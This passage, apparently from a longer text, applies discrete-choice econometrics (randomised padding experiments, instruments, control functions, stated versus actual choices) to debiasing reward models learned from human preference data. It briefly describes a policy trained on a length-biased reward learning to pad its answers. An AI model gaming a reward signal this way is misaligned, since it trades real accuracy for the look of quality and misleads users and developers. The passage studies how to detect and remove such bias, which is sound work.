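Probit, nested logit and mixed logit don't help, because they normally assume that the noise is unrelated to the measured features. Here the noise includes accuracy, which rises with length. A mixed logit would learn a distribution of length weights centred on the wrong value. Held-out pairs from the same source don't reveal the mistake, because longer responses are more accurate in those pairs too.

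A neural reward model takes the whole response as input, but it can't check every fact or run every program, so it may rely on signs of quality such as length, confident wording or neat formatting. Similarly, the models in the hospital study left out patients' doctors, and they greatly underestimated how many patients would move to the New York hospital that took in many doctors from a closed one.

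The most direct solution is to randomise the attribute. A developer could take existing responses, pad each one with 100 words that add no information, and ask annotators to compare the two versions. The reward model in the example predicts that the padded version will win 62% of the time. If the true rate is 50%, about 70 comparisons would be enough to make the difference two standard errors. The developer can then add such pairs to the training data.

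A developer who can influence an attribute but not control it exactly can use an instrument, which is a variable that changes the attribute, is unrelated to unmeasured quality, and affects the choice in no other way. For prices, economists use changes in production costs. For length, a developer could randomly tell the language model to aim for 100 or 200 words. Random assignment ensures that the instruction is unrelated to how hard the prompt is, but the instruction may still change more than the length, because a model with more room may also add useful facts.

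A control function uses the instrument in two steps. Let $z$ be the word target and $\ell$ the actual length, both in hundreds of words.

1. Regress length on the target, $\ell=a+\pi z+v$, and keep the residual $v$, the part of the length that the target doesn't explain.
2. Include the residual in the reward, $r=b\ell+\rho v+\dots$, and fit the choice model as usual.

In the example, suppose accuracy rises by 0.5 with each unit of $v$ but doesn't depend on the target. The estimates would then be $b=0$ and $\rho=0.5$, correctly indicating that length itself has no value. The ordinary standard errors are too small because they leave out the error in estimating $v$, so the analyst should compute them by repeating both steps on resampled data.

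This method suits a small model with a few text features. A large network that takes the whole response as input may be able to predict $v$ from the text and again use length as a sign of accuracy. Randomised rewrites are safer for such a network.

Even a perfect experiment measures only how an attribute affects annotators' choices. If annotators take length as a sign of accuracy, padded responses will win more often. A reward model can predict these choices accurately, but a policy trained on it will still pad its answers. To prevent that, the developer has to change the instructions, help annotators check the facts, or remove the effect of length from the reward.

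Yun and colleagues make the related point that changing one attribute may change others. For example, if an analyst forecasts travel under higher incomes but holds car ownership fixed, the forecast leaves out people who would buy a car. Their model learns which attributes depend on which others. It was only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more accurate than logit on held-out choices, but it gave different forecasts of how people would respond to policies, so accuracy couldn't show which forecasts were right. Similarly, a developer who tells a language model to be concise may change other attributes too, since the model may leave out warnings and examples as well as padding.

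### Stated and actual choices

Stated-choice surveys can cover products that don't exist yet, and the analyst can vary each attribute separately. McFadden says well-designed hypothetical choices have made forecasts for new products much better. But people don't have to spend time or money on what they choose in a survey, as they do when the choice is real.

Paid annotators make something close to stated choices. An annotator can prefer the program that looks cleaner without having to use it, whereas a user will find out whether it works. Users also bring their own prompts and know what they need. But they may choose hastily, and those who give feedback may not be typical.

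A developer can combine the two, using experiments with annotators to estimate many trade-offs and a smaller random sample of users to check which ones carry over. Suppose annotators prefer detailed answers to short ones 88% of the time, a gap of 2, but users do so only 62% of the time, a gap of 0.5. If the other gaps are also a quarter as large among users, a difference in scale alone could explain this, as with the specialists and crowd workers in the earlier example, and the developer can keep the annotators' trade-offs. Otherwise, the developer should estimate the weight on detail from users.

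Actual choices aren't always a good measure of what benefits people. McFadden notes that drivers respond more to parking charges than to the gradual loss of their car's value. Users may similarly notice an answer's tone at once but discover an error days later, or never. Where possible, the developer should also record what happened afterwards, such as whether the code ran or the user had to ask again.
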